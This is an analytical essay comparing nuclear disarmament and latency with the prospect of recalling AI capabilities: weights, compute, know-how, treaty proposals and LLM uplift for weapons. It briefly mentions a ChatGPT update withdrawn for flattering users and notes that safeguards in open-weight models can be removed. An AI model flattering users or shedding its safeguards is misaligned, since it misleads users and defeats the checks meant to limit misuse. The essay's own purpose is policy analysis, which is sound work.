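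| What the country kept | Material | Production | Skill | First bomb | Response complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 24 | 30 | 48 | 30 |
| Trained staff | 48 | 24 | 0 | 48 | 30 |
| Fissile material | 1 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Fissile material and trained staff | 1 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 36 |

A country that kept nothing would finish after 48 months, 18 months too late to escape a response. Keeping its trained staff would not help, because they would still have to wait for the material. With material already in store, the same country would finish after 30 months, six months before other governments could stop it. It could skip producing the material, which is the slowest job and the one outsiders are most likely to notice.

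In these examples, forgetting how to design weapons delays the country by six months if it has material in store and not at all if it doesn't. Forgetting how to run an enrichment plant would delay a country without stored material, because it would lengthen the slowest job. The two largest nuclear powers have enough material in store for thousands of weapons. If they kept it after disarming, much of other governments' warning time would depend on lost skill, which is hard to measure. Destroying the material would be safer.

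These examples cover only the making of a single bomb. Rebuilding a large arsenal would take much longer, even for a country that had kept all its know-how. American law requires the government to make 80 pits a year, which it does not yet do. At that rate, making new pits for the present American stockpile would take 46 years. Reusing the thousands of old pits at Pantex would shorten this greatly, so a disarming country has good reason to destroy its old pits. But a neighbour without nuclear weapons would worry most about the first few weapons the country rebuilt.

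### Japan and the uncertainty about latency

Japan is the usual example of nuclear latency. It has about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Britain and France. The roughly 8.6 tonnes in Japan would be enough for about 1,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Japan also has an enrichment plant, large rockets and a very capable engineering industry. It has never built a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA inspects all of its nuclear material.

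A Japanese government study, reported by the newspaper Sankei Shimbun in 2006, estimated that a prototype of a small warhead would take three to five years and several hundred engineers. People often say that Japan could have a bomb within months, but the two estimates may be for different weapons, a missile warhead and a crude bomb. The longer estimate also fits a country that has tonnes of plutonium but no experienced weapon designers, so its engineers would have to learn the work.

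Researchers often measure latency by counting plants, because plants are easier to find than skills. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach identified 31 countries that had built or run a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium between 1939 and 2012. Their list shows which countries have had a way to make fissile material. Neither the list nor any other public source shows how long each country would need for the rest of the work on a weapon, so although latency is supposed to mean a known time, that time is a guess for most countries.

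### Noticing and responding

The IAEA tries to detect the disappearance of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within about a year. Mayhew and colleagues say its inspections are meant to detect such losses early enough for other countries to act. A month is realistic where inspectors have full access to a known store. The system doesn't cover secret plants and design work unless someone finds them.

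Other governments may take longer to respond to a weapons programme than to notice it. North Korea made its programme obvious when it expelled inspectors in December 2002 and said a few weeks later that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years of warning and spent much of that time in negotiations. They were unwilling to go to war with a country that could shell Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

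In 2007 North Korea agreed to disable parts of its main nuclear site. The measures were meant to take about a year to reverse, which Cliff and colleagues call "hardly an irreversible setback". North Korea resumed separating plutonium in 2009. SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

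## What the nuclear record implies for recalling AI capabilities

People who think nobody can hold AI back often say that the genie is out of the bottle, which is the same argument people make about nuclear weapons. The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) replied that societies have put technological genies back before, and gave the example of the electric taxis that ran in London from 1897. The example fits his argument poorly, because the taxis disappeared while petrol engines were better and returned once batteries had improved.

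Most people use the best AI models over the internet, so the company that runs a model can easily switch it off. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much. But a company that switches off a model still has it, and rivals may soon have one as good. A recall comparable to nuclear disarmament would have to leave nobody able to use the capability and make it slow and difficult to recreate.

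### Comparing the parts

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The main parts compare as follows:

| What a nuclear weapon needs | Nearest equivalent in AI | Main difference |
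|---|---|---|
| Published physics | Published training methods | The methods are still improving quickly |
| Fissile material | Compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models | Chips wear out, but better methods need fewer of them |
| Designers' judgement and a weapons complex | The know-how of laboratory staff | Staff often change employers, and models are learning some of their skills |
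| No close equivalent | Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned | Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model |

The knowledge in the first row cannot be recalled. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and it is as permanently public as the physics of nuclear fission.

Proposals to control AI usually focus on compute. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on finite physical inputs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking each one and stopping smugglers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) counters that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as fissile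 material. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually make equally good ones.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) suggests that governments concentrate on compute because it suits the export controls they already know how to enforce, although data and algorithms also determine how well a model performs. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly suspected that fissile material drew attention because inspectors can count it. The focus on fissile material was better justified, however, because no improvement in method lets a country make a bomb without it.

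### A blueprint that already works

After Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the American bomb, Soviet scientists still needed four years to build their own. Someone who steals a model's weights can start using the model almost at once, because the file is the finished product as well as the blueprint. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it did.

The weights of an AI model have features of both explicit and tacit knowledge. People can store and copy them perfectly, like a drawing, but nobody can read them as instructions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the inner workings of such models as effectively opaque to human observers. A trained model is therefore something like a skill that people can copy without being able to explain it. The case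 for uninventing nuclear weapons depends on skill being lost when the people who hold it retire or die, but weights can outlast the people who trained them.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023 and that other developers soon built many new models from them. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that once anyone publishes the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction, the model is "irreversibly proliferated". Even Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI, accept that nobody could stop people from using models whose weights are already public. Their draft treaty is meant only to prevent extensive further training of such models.

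A company that had never released its model's weights could delete them, but it could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. Inspectors likewise could not rule out hidden copies of South Africa's weapon drawings. A hidden model would be easier to use, though, because it needs only a computer powerful enough to run it, whereas a drawing is of little use without uranium and a workshop.

Someone who stole a model's weights would not learn from them how to train a better model. In this respect the thief would resemble Ukraine in 1991, which had nuclear warheads but no means of making them, although the thief could copy the weights.

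Many companies deliberately publish their models' weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap seems somewhat larger for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

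This leaves little time for a recall. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous skill two months after releasing a closed model, and governments need another three months to agree on a response. If open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, an open-weight model with the same skill will by then have been public for a month.

### A pause that makes resuming cheaper

When a country stops making warheads it gradually loses skill, so a longer pause tends to make resuming harder. A pause in training large AI models could have the opposite effect if research on training methods continued. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of computer operations needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year:

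operations needed after t years = operations needed now ÷ 3^t

They would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. By their calculation, 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach that limit. After five years of progress at the estimated rate, training a model of the same ability would take 1/243 as many operations, and the same 16 chips could finish in three days. Benkard's estimate for airliners implies that five idle years would roughly double the labour needed to build each aircraft. A similar loss of know-how in AI would offset very little of the 243-fold saving.

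The saving during a real pause would probably be smaller. The estimate comes from a period when companies were buying more and more chips, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, which a pause would restrict. Some improvements, including the transformer, also save more in large training runs than in small ones. But progress can come in jumps, as when the transformer reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a limit on training compute would not by itself pause AI development.

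Centrifuges made fissile material easier to produce too, but a centrifuge plant still needs uranium.

### How fast newcomers have learned

Training a leading model also takes practical skill, and one way to judge how much is by how quickly new laboratories have acquired it. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the founding of Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot to between 2021 and 2023. All five had competitive models within a few years.

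Some of these companies, like Britain's bomb project, began with veterans of an earlier effort. Anthropic's founders had spent two to four years at OpenAI, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which adds that every leading laboratory keeps losing operational understanding as staff leave. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier research showing that firms gain know-how by hiring engineers from companies that already have it. Confidentiality agreements can protect particular secrets, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that they do not stop people from taking general expertise to a new job. This suggests that tacit knowledge matters in AI but spreads easily, whereas nuclear weapons designers rarely had another employer to go to.

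DeepSeek is a better test of whether newcomers can learn without veterans, because it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much training compute, although its figure for o1 is a guess. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

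These delays are much shorter than the four years Soviet scientists needed. Yet the newcomers still had to work by trial and error. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, much as Khariton's team had to repeat American calculations and trials. The delays may be shorter because an AI experiment needs only computing time, so a laboratory can run many and fail often. Some know-how also remains private. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* calls the structure of the leading laboratories' training teams a closely guarded secret.

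Newcomers can also learn to build an AI model by using an existing one, which no country could do with a bomb. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a leading model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several times over, but doubts that this is enough to overcome a rival with ten times as much.

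*Are open models catching up*, an article in the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, finds that each generation of open models has taken half as long as the last to match the first closed model of its era. If that continues, laboratories will have even less time to withdraw a capability before others copy it.

### Research skill as a file

An AI laboratory's scarcest skill may be judging which experiments are worth running, much like a weapons designer's sense of when to distrust a calculation. If models acquired this judgement, people could copy it as a file. Companies can already use their best models to speed up their research. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains so far were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

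In August 2026 models were still worse than people at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) argues that models pick up some tacit knowledge in training, including some they cannot express, but predicts that the tacit knowledge they still lack will limit their performance on the hardest tasks.

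Even partial success would make uninvention less likely. A laboratory could close for thirty years, keep its model weights and a few working machines, and reopen with some of its research judgement intact. Collins might object that judgement comes from a living community, and that a model stored for thirty years would be thirty years out of date. But if the whole field had stopped, the model would be missing little.

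### What could still be lost

AI chips are easier to take away than model weights. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. AI chips also typically last only a few years, whereas the uranium in South Africa's vault is as usable as it was in 1990.

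Suppose that governments stopped all production of AI chips, and a fifth of the remaining ones failed each year. After five years a third would still work:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

If training methods had kept improving threefold a year, those chips could train models as capable as 80 times the original number could have trained with the old methods:

0.33 × 3^5 ≈ 80

If research had stopped too, the remaining chips would be worth only a third of the original stock. Chip wear would therefore help a recall much more if governments could also stop the research. Chips might also last longer than this, since companies now replace many working chips because better ones are on sale.

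Dismantling the chip industry would be more drastic. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure, about as long as Cliff and colleagues allowed for a state that had given up its entire nuclear industry. Chipmaking skills could well be forgotten in the way MacKenzie and Spinardi described, because they depend on constant practice in specialised factories. Rebuilding is much quicker if the chips are left in place. Finke cites a company that fitted out a leading data centre in about four months.

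The people who train models would be harder to replace than the published methods. Scher and colleagues count 470 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 to Google's Gemini 1.5. They quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a leading model. Nuclear weapons design likewise depended on a few dozen good designers within a much larger workforce.

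Hendrycks and his co-authors describe much AI research as tinkering without theory. If so, a team may not know which details make its recipe work. The original makers of Fogbank had the same problem, and their successors struggled to reproduce the material. Knowledge of what people tried and rejected might be lost first, because they have little reason to record it. But if a company saves the code and data from a training run, it has a far more complete record than Fogbank's makers left. Nobody has tested how well a new team could resume work from such an archive after ten years.

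### What the proposals would do about know-how

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban the largest training runs and supervise medium-sized ones. Within 120 days, its members would put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites.

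The draft would also ban doing, publishing or teaching research that makes training cheaper or chips better. The coalition could check on researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. It would offer asylum to whistle-blowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI undetected.

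One precedent cited for the draft treaty is the Moscow centre for former Soviet weapons scientists, although Western grants to such scientists also helped to preserve weapons skills. The treaty would probably preserve AI skills too, because companies could keep running existing models and training smaller ones. Preserving them makes sense because the treaty's designers want the halt to end once AI is safe. The halt is closer to the nuclear test moratorium, when laboratories stayed open, than to uninvention.

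*Superintelligence Strategy* focuses on preventing dangerous models from spreading in the first place. Hendrycks, who runs an AI safety organisation, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. They want companies to protect weights and research ideas from terrorists, but think it implausible that companies could keep these from a superpower. Many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese citizens, and expelling them would send their skills abroad. In a study Hatz describes, the philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord thought key ideas would leak even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos.

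Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect states to deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to bombing data centres. Such attacks could stop a rival from finishing a model but would be much less useful for recalling one, because a backup copy of the weights would be easier to hide than the barrel Mahdi Obeidi buried in his garden. Most of the people who knew how to do the work would probably survive too, as in Iran.

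Another difference, according to AI Frontiers' critique of the nuclear comparison, is that even a crude, old bomb transforms its owner's position, whereas an AI model's value depends on how good it is. A few hidden copies of an old model might therefore matter less than a few hidden bombs, as long as everyone else had something better. A successful recall would take those better models away, so the last copy, like the last nuclear arsenal, could be worth more than any copy is today. If only criminals still had a model that finds software flaws, for example, they could attack systems that nobody else had a comparable tool to repair.

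### Do language models weaken the barrier to weapons?

AI could also make nuclear weapons harder to uninvent. By answering questions, a language model might supply some of the relational knowledge that Collins's laser builders got from visits and telephone calls. But it cannot supply fissile material or the manual skill that comes from practice.

The best public evidence comes from biology. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues gave models and expert virologists difficult questions about solving practical laboratory problems. The experts averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. Much of the test covered knowledge that people usually pick up from colleagues.

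Doing laboratory work takes more than the ability to answer questions about it. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial, published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some used language models and the internet, and others used only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with models completed the core tasks, against 7 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but that could also have been chance.

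The trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not remove the need for practice, but so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

For nuclear weapons, such help would matter most to a state that already had fissile material but no experienced designers. The AI Frontiers article adds that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire, and compares it to having more physics PhDs, which governments don't regulate like weapons. But training a physicist takes years, while anyone with the chips can run another copy of a model.

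AI companies have tried to withhold this help without withdrawing their models. Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the NNSA, the American agency responsible for warheads. The agency first tested whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The two then built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests and that the company now uses it on real conversations.

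Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic could have built the classifier alone, because Anthropic has the conversations but lacks the secret knowledge that the NNSA uses to judge which questions are worrying and cannot fully publish. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the agency drew up a list of warning signs, and the partners checked the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts. That is too few to measure rare mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a hundred harmless conversations, a million such conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms.

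The classifier works only because people use Claude through Anthropic's computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such a filter and, as Semafor notes, can remove the safeguards built into the model itself. Developers of those models have to decide what help to withhold before they publish the weights.
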